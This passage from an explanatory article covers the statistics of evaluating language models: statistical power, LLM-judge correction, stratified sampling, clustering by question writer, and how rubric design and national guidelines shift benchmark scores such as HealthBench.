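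Asking each question several times lowers σ. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Achieving the same improvement by adding questions would require tripling the set. The gain is this large because the example assumes that run-to-run noise makes up three quarters of the variance. In another of Miller's examples, which has no run-to-run noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

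### Is OpenScholar's lead large enough?

OpenScholar's small model led GPT-4o by 6.1 points on 100 computer science questions. Whether 100 questions are enough to detect a lead that size depends on σ. For several values of σ, the table gives the 95% interval around the observed lead, the power of a 100-question test if the true lead is 6.1 points, and the number of questions needed for 80% power.

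| σ | 95% interval for the lead | Power with 100 questions | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 3.1 to 9.1 | 98% | 48 |
| 20 | 2.1 to 10.1 | 86% | 84 |
| 25 | 1.1 to 11.1 | 68% | 132 |
| 30 | 0.1 to 12.1 | 53% | 190 |
| 35 | −0.8 to 13.0 | 41% | 258 |

The lead over GPT-4o is significant if σ, the standard deviation of the per-question score differences between the two systems, is below about 31 points. The set was large enough to detect the lead reliably if σ is below about 22. If each system's question scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.4, σ is about 22. The lead is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and a repeat on 100 new questions could easily give a lead of 3 or 9 points.

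In the same results, OpenScholar running on GPT-4o scored 57.7 and GPT-4o alone scored 45.0. That lead of 12.7 points would be significant for any σ below 64, which covers almost any plausible case. A 70-billion-parameter version of OpenScholar scored 52.5, and its lead of 1.4 points over the small model would be significant only if σ were below about 7.

Blind comparisons with an expert's answer need more questions, because nearly every comparison is discordant. Graders preferred OpenScholar's small model in 51% of comparisons and the experts in 37%, which gives a d of 0.88 and a lead of 14 points. If each of the 108 questions counts once, the 95% interval for that lead is about −4 to 32 points, and the minimum detectable difference is 24 points. Using several graders on some questions would narrow the interval a little. The result is compatible with a tie, whereas the 70% preference for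 the GPT-4o version is well beyond chance.

### A history of underpowered tests

Card and colleagues examined how often language-processing research had this problem. Their method works for almost any significance test. They assume a true difference and an agreement rate between two systems, simulate thousands of data sets, run the test on each, and count how often it finds a significant difference with the correct sign.

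They applied this to GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests that was then the standard benchmark, using 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers. On the three smallest test sets, the average improvement that papers reported was well below what the set could reliably detect:

| GLUE test set | Examples | Minimum detectable difference | Average reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
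| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

Most of the papers had not reported a significance test, so Card and colleagues predicted the missing results from the other comparisons. They estimated that only 46% of the experiments had adequate power and that about 51% of the improvements would have been significant.

Studies with human raters looked worse. The team collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a large conference in the field. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. In simulations based on the variation in four large rating data sets, this design usually lacked adequate power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even in the data with the least variation, detecting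 a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

These figures are from 2020, and the GLUE tests are long obsolete. But 100 items is still an ordinary size for an expert-written set.

### Why weak tests exaggerate

Besides hiding real differences, low power inflates the ones that reach significance. Suppose A's true lead is 5 points on a 120-question set with d = 27.5%. The standard error is 4.8 points, so an observed lead has to reach 9.3 points to be significant. A reaches that threshold only when chance favours it in the sample, and its observed lead is then at least 1.9 times the true lead.

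| True lead | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant differences | Share with the wrong system ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 80% | 14.6 points | almost none |
| 10 | 57% | 13.3 | almost none |
| 5 | 18% | 11.9 | under 1% |
| 2 | 7% | 11.4 | 12% |

The average statistically significant difference hardly changes as the true lead falls from 10 points to 2, so a reader can learn little about the true lead from the size of a significant difference. Statisticians call an exaggerated difference a Type M error (for magnitude) and a reversed one a Type S error (for sign).

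Card and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 65% of people prefer system B. With 100 people, a test detects the preference more than 80% of the time, and the samples that give a significant result average about 66% preferring B. With 25 people, the test detects it about 30% of the time, and the samples that give a significant result average 76%.

If developers publish only significant improvements, the published leads from small sets must be too large on average. Card and colleagues looked for signs of this in the human-rating studies and found that smaller studies reported slightly larger effects, but the correlation was weak (−0.07) and not significant. It is less clear how much this selection has distorted the literature.

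### What 50, 200 and 1,000 questions can decide

About 50 questions are enough to detect a large gap between systems, roughly 19 points of accuracy or 8 points on a rubric with σ = 20. They can also show that a system is far from usable. If it gets 10 of 50 right, for example, the Wilson interval is 11% to 33%. But 50 questions cannot rank systems of similar quality. A test of this size would miss a true lead of 7.5 points about five times in six, so finding "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

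With 200 questions, evaluators can detect differences of about 10 points of accuracy or 4 rubric points. That is enough to justify replacing a system with a much better one, but a 5-point lead in accuracy would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time.

With 1,000 questions, the limits are about 4.6 and 1.8 points. Evaluators would detect a 5-point lead in accuracy 86% of the time and a 2-point lead less than a quarter of the time. Leading systems often differ by 2 points or less, and hardly any expert-written set with right-or-wrong scores is large enough to detect a difference that small.

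A buyer who must choose between two systems needs less evidence than someone who wants to prove that one is better. If the systems cost the same, the buyer should take the one with the higher score. If one system is truly 5 points better, it scores higher on about 75% of 50-question sets and 85% of 120-question sets.

All of these figures assume independent questions. If each expert writes several, the set is worth fewer questions than it contains.

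### Correcting many judge scores with a few expert ones

Many projects have plenty of questions and model answers but few expert verdicts. An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its scores alone are a poor substitute for those verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with the ground truth on 90% of answers can still misstate a system's score by 10 points in either direction. The bias can also differ between systems. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers to the MMLU test as the key, the order of the top ten models changed markedly, even though those answers are 79% accurate.

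Prediction-powered inference combines both kinds of score. Experts grade a random sample of n answers, and the judge grades those and N others. The estimate is

expert mean + λ × (judge's mean on the N answers − judge's mean on the n answers).

If the judge gives the N answers higher marks than the n, the experts' sample was probably a little harder than average, and the formula raises their score accordingly. A judge that is uniformly lenient does no harm, because its leniency cancels out in the subtraction. The weight λ reflects how far to trust the judge. The best value is the covariance of the expert and judge scores divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's scores. It gives

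variance = (variance of expert scores/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between the expert and judge scores.

Suppose experts pass 84 of system A's 120 answers and the judge passes 91. They both pass 79 and both fail 24, so they agree on 86%, and the correlation between their verdicts is 0.65. The judge also grades another 2,000 answers and passes 78% of them. With the best λ, which is 0.66, the estimate is 70 + 0.66 × (78 − 75.8), or 71.4%, and the standard error falls from 4.2 points to 3.2. Without the judge, the same precision would have taken about 200 expert verdicts.

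The formula also works for comparisons if evaluators replace each score with the difference between A's and B's scores on that question. ρ then becomes the correlation between the experts' differences and the judge's. This correlation may well be lower than the one for single scores, so evaluators should measure it separately.

λ should be estimated from the data. The original version of the method fixes it at 1, which can make the estimate worse than the experts' scores alone if the judge is weak. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) used an older model's results to help estimate a newer model's accuracy on 34 types of task. With λ fixed at 1, the typical error rose from 8.2 points to 10.6. With a fitted λ of about a third, it was 8.0.

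The second condition is that the experts' sample must be random. Kawano and colleagues took conversations that the users themselves had rated, made rejected responses about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, and analysed the result as though the sample were random. The estimates stayed biased as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the truth much less often than they should. Correcting with a judge doesn't remove this bias. Expert grades are therefore a poor basis for any of these methods if the experts graded answers that caught their eye or that somebody complained about.

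### The limit on what a judge can save

Even unlimited judge scores can multiply the effective number of expert verdicts by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better when scores are right-or-wrong and sampling is random. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the system answers correctly. The judge scores can then at best double the effective number of expert verdicts.

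The condition usually holds at the frontier. If a new system is right 90% of the time, a rule that passes every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time, so a judge with 90% agreement is no better by that measure.

The actual saving can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose a system is right on 90% of questions, and a judge passes 94.4% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with the experts on 90% of answers and passes 90% of them, so it has no overall bias. But ρ² is only 0.20, so 100 expert verdicts combined with the judge's are about as informative as 125 expert verdicts alone. The agreement rate, which many papers cite as proof that a judge is good enough, is therefore a poor measure of how much expert work the judge can replace.

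Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. When judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, the largest possible saving stayed below a factor of two in all but one case, where the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. These models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

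The saving can exceed a factor of two when grading is much easier than answering, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. In the general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many errors as the system can save up to a factor of four. A good rubric might make grading easy enough for this, since checking whether an answer mentions four required points is easier than writing the answer. But experts must still write a rubric for every question, and the saving applies only to grading.

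### Choosing which answers the experts grade

Judge scores can also help evaluators choose which answers the experts score. In stratified sampling, evaluators sort all the answers by judge score, divide them into perhaps ten equal groups, and take a random sample from each. They then average the experts' scores, weighting each group by its size. This prevents the sample from containing too many good or bad answers by chance, to the extent that the judge's scores separate good answers from bad ones.

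In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this on four data sets that people had already graded in full. They hid the human grades, let each method sample a quarter of them, and compared its estimate with the result from all the grades. Without stratification, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher than with it on three sets of human preferences. On the fourth set, where 19 systems had answered the same 1,000 questions with citations, the error was nearly three times as high for some systems.

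After stratification, prediction-powered correction reduced the remaining error by only 1.0% to 5.3%, even with the best possible weights, which nobody would know in practice. The two methods use the same information, so evaluators who can choose their sample in advance may as well stratify and take a plain weighted average. Correction remains useful when the experts have already graded a simple random sample.

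More elaborate schemes give extra expert labels to the groups of answers where the judge's scores imply the most uncertainty. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, in one case by half, but raised it by 72% for another. In that case, the scheme had cut one group's share from 25 labels to 5 because the judge's scores implied almost no uncertainty there, yet people accepted only 77% of the group's answers.

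A scheme that estimates most systems' scores more accurately can still be worse at identifying the best system. With 250 labels per system, treating the groups equally identified the best of the 19 systems in 99.07% of trials, compared with 97.21% for the more accurate scheme. With 100 labels, the rates were 89.9% and 85.8%. This is partly because schemes that choose different questions for each system lose some of the benefit of a paired comparison.

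Liu and colleagues found a scheme that chose the best system slightly more often, in 99.40% of trials. It used some of the labels for a pilot, then moved the allocation of the rest halfway towards the one estimated from the pilot. But its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time, and on the preference data the same adjustment helped in one of eight cases. They recommend starting with five to ten groups and proportional sampling, and using fewer groups if labels are very scarce. In one data set that already had four categories of task, dividing each category into ten left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each when there were 100 labels in total.

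For a fixed pool of questions, stratification brings the estimate closer to the score experts would have given if they had graded the whole pool. It does not make a pool of 200 questions more representative of the wider population, so the minimum detectable differences for 200 questions still apply to conclusions beyond the pool.

Using statistical models to pick a small subset of an existing benchmark has shown less promise. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Zhang and others, in which no such method consistently beat a random subset when the system being tested was more accurate than those used to build the statistical model. This matters for evaluating new systems, which may be more accurate than the earlier ones.

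A better judge may be a cheaper improvement than any of these schemes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared a corrected cheap judge with a frontier model at finding the top few systems. The corrected judge cost less to find a given share of them, but the frontier judge found them all for about 42 cents. When a single expert-written question costs over $100, saving money on the judge makes little sense.

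### Borrowing strength between topics

Users often want a score for each topic, and these scores are much noisier than the overall one. If 120 questions cover six topics equally, each topic has 20 questions. A system with 70% accuracy then has a standard error of about 10 points on each topic, so its lowest topic score will often be low by chance.

Empirical Bayes methods pull each topic's score towards what the other topics suggest:

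estimate = γ × topic's own score + (1 − γ) × predicted score, with γ = V/(V + S).

Here V is the variance in true accuracy between topics that the prediction doesn't explain, and S is the sampling variance of the topic's own score. In the simplest version, the predicted score is the overall average. Suppose A gets 10 of 20 questions right on one topic and 70% right overall, and true topic accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Then V is 0.0064, S is about 0.0105 and γ is 0.38, so the estimate for that topic is 62% instead of 50%. If A had scored 50% on 200 questions, γ would be 0.86 and the estimate about 53%.

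Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, found that estimates combining topic scores with predictions were consistently more accurate than either alone. The combined estimates also had narrower intervals, with close to the right coverage.

The gain depends heavily on the quality of the prediction. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on their 34 task types from about 27 graded questions each. Pulling the scores towards a common average barely reduced the typical error of 8.2 points. The error fell to 6.1 points when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and to 5.9 when they then shared more information among task types from the same benchmark. Reducing the error from 8.2 to 5.9 points by grading alone would take nearly twice as many questions. A new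 expert-written set has no results from earlier models, so its builders should expect a smaller gain until several models have answered its questions.

The method lowers the average error across topics by moving unusual scores towards the rest, so it can hide a topic on which the system really is much worse. This is a drawback for safety-critical uses. A hospital whose system answers 10 of 20 questions on drug interactions correctly would do better to commission more questions on that topic than to rely on the adjusted score of 62%.

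## When several questions share a writer

The calculations so far treat the 120 questions in the invented example as independent, but twelve specialists wrote ten each. One specialist's questions often cover the topics that person knows best, at a similar level of difficulty and in a similar style, and their reference answers reflect one person's idea of a complete answer. If a system does well on nine of them, it will probably do well on the tenth too, so the tenth adds less information than a question from a new writer would.

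### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variance in scores that lies between writers:

ρ = variance between writers / (variance between writers + variance within writers).

ρ is the correlation between a system's scores on two questions by the same writer. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who wrote a question. If ρ is 1, a system gets the same score on all of a writer's questions, so ten of them provide no more information than one.

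Let σ² be the total variance of a question's score. The average over one writer's m questions then has a variance of σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), and more questions from that writer shrink only the second term. Averaging over k writers divides the variance by k, which gives

variance of the mean score = σ²/(km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance for km independent questions. The second is the design effect, which survey statisticians devised for samples of people from the same neighbourhoods. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the design effect.

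| ρ | Design effect with 10 questions per writer | Effective sample size of the 120 questions | Upper limit for 12 writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 83 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 63 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 32 | 40 |

The last column is k/ρ, the effective sample size if each writer wrote an unlimited number of questions. At ρ = 0.3, thousands of questions from the same twelve people would give less precision than 40 independent ones.

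Twelve people also wrote the 108 full answers in ScholarQABench, an average of nine each. If ρ were 0.1, the comparisons with those answers would give as much information as about 60 independent ones. The interval for the lead of OpenScholar's small model over the experts, about −4 to 32 points, would widen to about −10 to 38.

The effect can be much larger when a few sources supply many questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, has 5,180 questions based on only 118 rules for diagnosing faults, or about 45 per rule. Intervals that treat the rule as the unit are on average 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. The paper reports a ρ of 0.896 and an effective sample size of about 130, but intervals 3.2 times as wide imply a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. Perhaps the reported ρ is the reliability of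 a rule's average score, mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which is also called an intraclass correlation, rather than the single-question version that the design effect requires.

The value of ρ also depends on how evaluators score the answers. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports a ρ of about zero for a model's raw scores on reading-comprehension questions about the same paragraph, but 0.064 after a cut-off turned those scores into yes-or-no results. A ρ calculated from rubric totals may therefore be wrong for pass-or-fail verdicts on the same answers.

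### A comparison needs its own ρ

If one writer's questions are hard for both A and B, both scores fall, but the difference between them may not change. A comparison therefore needs the ρ of the score differences, which may be smaller than the ρ of the scores. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study in which four models answered the same 120 prompts, makes a similar point. When every model answers every prompt, grouping by prompt makes the comparison between models more precise, so applying a design effect based on single scores would widen the comparison's interval when it should be narrower.

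The results in *DiagnosticIQ* suggest that the difference can be considerable. When the team compared the top two models using rules instead of questions as the units, the t statistic fell from 1.43 to 0.66 and the p-value rose from 0.15 to 0.51. That drop corresponds to a design effect of roughly 5, about half the one for single scores. (The estimate is rough, because the change of unit also gives every rule equal weight.)

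However, the ρ of the differences is sometimes large enough to matter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The median ρ within subjects was only 0.001, but it was 0.036 for the models ranked fourth and fifth, because their gap came mainly from particular subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, this gave a design effect of 31.5. The number of questions needed to detect a gap of that size rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

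The same could happen with writers if one system's answers suit some of them much better than others. But with ten questions per writer, a ρ of 0.036 would give a design effect of only 1.3.

### The clustered standard error

Evaluators can also calculate the standard error from the grouped scores without estimating ρ first. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists use for grouped data:

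SE = √(Σ (writer's total deviation)²) / n.

Evaluators subtract the overall mean from the score on each of a writer's questions, then add up the differences to get that writer's total deviation. They square these totals when calculating the standard error, so it grows if the scores on a writer's questions mostly deviate in the same direction. Deviations in opposite directions largely cancel out before the total is squared.

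Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column here gives the ρ that the ratio implies if all groups are the same size.

| Test | What a group shares | Questions per group | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A text passage | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
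| RACE-H | A text passage | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

On DROP, an analyst who ignored the passages would publish an interval one third as wide as it should be.

To compare two models, evaluators apply the same formula to the score differences. Suppose A's net leads on the twelve writers' sets of questions are +5, +3, +2, +2, +1, +1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1 and −2, for a total of nine. The average is 0.75 questions per writer, and the squared deviations from it add up to 44.25. The clustered standard error is √44.25/120, or 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary paired calculation.

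### When there are few writers

With few writers, the clustered standard error is usually too small. The formula measures deviations from the observed mean, which the same writers determined, so with k writers the estimated variance is only about (k − 1)/k of what it should be. It is about 8% too small with twelve writers and a third too small with three. If one person wrote the whole set, the deviations sum to zero, so the standard error is zero. The standard error also varies more from sample to sample when there are few writers, so 1.96 is too small a multiplier for a 95% confidence interval.

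With k writers, the simplest correction is to multiply the variance by k/(k − 1) and replace 1.96 with the value from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.20 for twelve writers. A's lead then has an interval of −5.2 to 20.2 points, instead of −1.8 to 16.8. When every writer contributes the same number of questions, evaluators can get the same result more easily by averaging the differences for each writer and calculating an ordinary t interval from the twelve averages. More elaborate corrections, such as CR2, are useful when writers contribute unequal numbers of questions.

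*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested a similar correction for single scores. Anglin simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% on texts by 5 to 50 people, with a ρ of about 0.1. With about 30 texts per person, a nominal 95% interval that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and also multiplying that size by (1.96/t)² raised it to 94.7%. Anglin's small-sample version of the bootstrap, which resampled each person with all their texts, gave 91.7%.

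For system A's score of 70%, a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size from 120 questions to 63, and the t correction reduces it further to 50. This widens the Wilson interval from 61.3%–77.5% to 56.3%–80.9%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also recommends a small-sample correction, and cites simulations in which corrected standard errors gave more accurate results than the bootstrap.

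The wild cluster bootstrap tests whether A and B are equally good without relying on the t distribution. For each writer, evaluators randomly either keep the signs of all the differences between A and B or reverse them all. They then recalculate the t statistic, and repeat the process many times. With twelve writers, there are 4,096 possible combinations of signs. In the example, 29% of them give a lead at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, so the p-value is 0.29. McNemar's test, which treats the questions as independent, gives 0.16. With five writers, there are only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.06 and no result can be significant at the 5% level.

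A hierarchical model gives each writer's questions their own accuracy, drawn from a distribution around the overall one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers this more principled than putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent questions. Bowyer and colleagues draw each group's accuracy from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, where θ is the overall accuracy and d controls how similar the groups are. They draw random pairs of θ and d from a prior and weight each pair by how well it predicts the results, as in their paired comparison. In their simulations of small sets, this was the only method with correct coverage at every size, while the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow.

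However, they simulated the data from the same prior that the model used, so good coverage was to be expected. That prior also assumes strong grouping. In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + d), and under the prior for d, the probability that ρ is below 0.1 is only about 1 in 8,000. A prior that favours larger values of d would better suit evaluators who expect weaker grouping.

### Borrowing ρ from earlier results

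All of these methods have to estimate how much writers differ using only the writers in the set. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) instead estimates ρ from separate data and checks whether it predicts how much scores actually vary.

In one test, a small mathematics model answered problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates, each with many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew evaluations of 100 problems from varying numbers of templates.

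| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary interval | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, even though scores varied more than three times as much with ten templates as with 100.

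Qiu then estimated ρ from a pilot based on 15 of the original questions behind the templates and used it to predict the variation on the other 85. The median estimate was 0.74. For ten templates, the textbook design effect predicted a standard deviation 2.77 times that of the 100-template design, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The textbook formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the 100-template design used much of the pool, which made its scores unusually stable. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 splits of the data, and individual predictions ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high.

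The correction matters for writers only if the conclusion is about a small, fixed group of them. If 12 of a hospital's 15 doctors write the questions and the conclusion is only about agreement with those 15, little uncertainty about writers remains. If the conclusion should hold for doctors in general, the textbook formula applies.

The other main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu estimated ρ from the public results of ten randomly chosen systems and made predictions for 119 others. The median ρ across pilots was only 0.037. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 tasks chosen at random and 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. The predicted ratio of the standard deviations was 1.27 and the median measured ratio was 1.25, so the 40 tasks from two repositories gave about the same precision as 26 random ones. Results from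 three earlier systems predicted the ratio nearly as well.

These predictions work for a typical system, but ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. Much of the similarity within repositories came from task difficulty. After Qiu adjusted for how many other systems had solved each task, the median ρ across all systems fell from 0.034 to 0.012.

Borrowing ρ also improved the intervals' coverage. Qiu multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the GSM-Symbolic problems outside the pilot, the ordinary interval had 54% coverage with ten templates, while the widened interval had between 93% and 98% for all the designs with repeated templates. On SWE-bench, widening raised coverage with a single repository from 83% to about 94%. Resampling whole repositories instead gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, because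 a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

The method worked less well when a model got credit for solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. In that case, the widened intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Evaluators should therefore estimate ρ for the score they will publish and check the widened interval for any score that isn't a simple average.

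### A good fit does not prove clustering

Qiu also grouped the 500 problems of MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and drew evaluations from 12 of the 35 groups at a time. The design effect predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times as large as for ungrouped problems, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the intervals raised their coverage from 58% to 95%. But when Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulties the same in every draw, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time. The extra variation came from the changing mix. The formula fits any grouping that explains some of the variance.

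The same confusion can arise with writers. If the only cardiologist writes all the cardiology questions, a high ρ by writer may just mean that cardiology is hard. Evaluators should first fix how many questions each topic gets and then calculate ρ among writers within a topic, which requires at least two writers per topic.

Qiu's groups are templates and code repositories, so applying these results to writers is an inference. No study seems to have measured ρ by writer in an evaluation of language models. Variants of one template are nearly the same problem, so 0.74 is probably far too high for questions that one expert writes separately. The repository figure may be closer, but questions by one writer also share that writer's judgment of what counts as a complete answer. Values between 0.05 and 0.3 are therefore assumptions for planning, which anyone who has recorded who wrote each question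 can replace with an estimate.

### Choosing writers and questions per writer

For a fixed number of questions, having more writers improves precision. Anglin calculated that for 400 texts, with a ρ of 0.1 and an accuracy of 90%, the interval was ±4.3 points with ten texts per person and ±9.3 with 50. With one question per writer, the ordinary interval already reflects differences between writers. But recruiting and briefing more writers costs money, and evaluators need at least two questions from some writers to estimate ρ.

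If recruiting and briefing a writer costs C and each question costs c, the number of questions per writer that gives the largest effective sample for the budget is

m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Suppose a new writer costs as much as four questions. The best number of questions per writer is then six if ρ is 0.1 and three if ρ is 0.3. The budget for twelve writers with ten questions each would also pay for nearly 19 writers with five each. The total number of questions would fall from 120 to about 93, but the effective sample size would rise from 63 to 67 at ρ = 0.1 and from 32 to 42 at ρ = 0.3.

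When ρ is unknown, a reasonable rule is to recruit at least 15 writers, ask each for about five questions, and divide every major topic among several writers. The t multiplier is 2.14 with 15 writers, compared with 2.78 with five writers. If the budget allows more questions, evaluators should add writers before asking the existing ones for more.

To plan a comparison, evaluators multiply the number of independent questions they need by the design effect for the score differences. In the example, detecting a true 10-point difference takes about 210 independent questions. If ρ for the differences is 0.05, it takes about 250 questions when 50 writers contribute five each, or 305 when about 30 writers contribute ten each.

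## How a writer's background shapes the reference answer

Recruiting more writers makes the results depend less on who happened to take part, but it doesn't reduce the effect of habits that all the writers share. Suppose all twelve writers in the invented example trained in one country, whose national guideline differs from a neighbour's. On 12 of the 21 questions that only system A got right, B gave the answer that the neighbour's guideline recommends. If graders accepted either guideline, B would overtake A, with 87 right answers to 84. With 1,200 questions from the same writers, the guideline would still shift the comparison by about 10 percentage points in A's favour, and the interval around A's lead would be much narrower.

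Writers also decide which questions to ask, how much detail to expect, what to leave out as obvious, what style to write in, and whether to use a language model. Collecting more questions from the same people would not remove the effects of these choices.

### Which questions, and whose rules

Writers tend to ask about what they see at work, which favours systems that are strong in the same areas. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, used a language model to sort 3,667 prompts from this medical set by specialty, and 53% fell under family medicine, internal medicine or emergency medicine. Weakness in vascular surgery would barely lower a system's score on this mix. That may be reasonable when evaluating a public chatbot, but not a system for a surgical department. Setting topic quotas addresses this better than adding questions.

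National rules can matter even when a benchmark covers the right topics. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), which checked all 5,000 HealthBench scenarios against Japanese practice, cites a criterion for giving a US or Russian hotline number when a user has suicidal thoughts.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such mismatches. Physicians adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japan, and the team scored 18 models with both the adapted version and a plain machine translation. In 44 cases the conversation was the same in both versions, so an LLM judge could grade the same answers against both rubrics. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria with new wording, and on 25.5% of the criteria that physicians had adapted to Japanese healthcare. It changed on 7.3% of the criteria that were identical in both versions,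 which reflects the judge's inconsistency.

One conversation, about acute chest pain, was originally in Brazilian Portuguese. The translated rubric gives nine points for naming Brazil's emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers (three from each model) received them. The adapted rubric uses Japan's number, 119, instead, and 48 answers included it. One answer by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one.

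The average score was only 2.7 points higher under the adapted rubrics than under the translated ones, and the model rankings were similar. But the five commercial models gained between 4.5 and 7.8 points, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lost 2.1. Weblab-MedLLM, which had extra training on Japanese medical material, was 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol under the translated rubrics and 6.4 points behind under the adapted ones. National rules explain only part of these shifts, because the physicians also corrected errors in the original rubrics and the conversation changed in 35 cases.

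Evaluators can also take their criteria from published guidelines. *GAPS* (2025) recommends this and criticises HealthBench because its writers weighted each point without a transparent rationale. Criteria from guidelines are easier to check, but they replace the writer's views with the publisher's. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) relies on *BMJ Best Practice* and lists this dependence on a single editorial source as a limitation. Even that publisher has separate US and international editions, and the study uses 82 pairs of them to test regional differences.

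### Detail, length and what goes without saying

Rubrics differ widely in length. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese medical set, reports that HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation, while ClinConsensus has 30 for every case. A longer rubric favours systems that write long, thorough answers, since each extra point in an answer is another chance to match a criterion.

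A short reference answer can lead graders to undervalue longer model answers. Four to six experts independently answered each question in *WHBench* (2026), a women's health set, and their answers averaged 94 words. Models typically write 200 to 500 words. If a grader only checks agreement with a 94-word answer, the extra material gets no credit, and a strict grader may mark it down as unsupported.

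Experts also leave out what they expect the reader to know. The six answers that failed the Japanese emergency criterion told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department, but didn't give the emergency number. Most people in Japan presumably know it but a tourist might not, so whether the omission is a fault depends on the reader the writer had in mind.

Some evaluators correct scores for answer length. *HealthBench Professional*, a later set based on clinicians' chats with ChatGPT, deducts 0.00294 percentage points for each character beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses 5.9 points (*MDIA*, 2026). *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same procedure to HealthBench's hardest questions, but with a larger penalty that would deduct 15.7 points from an answer of that length. Before the correction, the medical model KMed-31B was ahead of both GPT-5.6-sol and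 Claude Opus 5. After it, KMed-31B scored 25.3, GPT-5.6-sol 41.2 and Claude Opus 5 32.0. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700.

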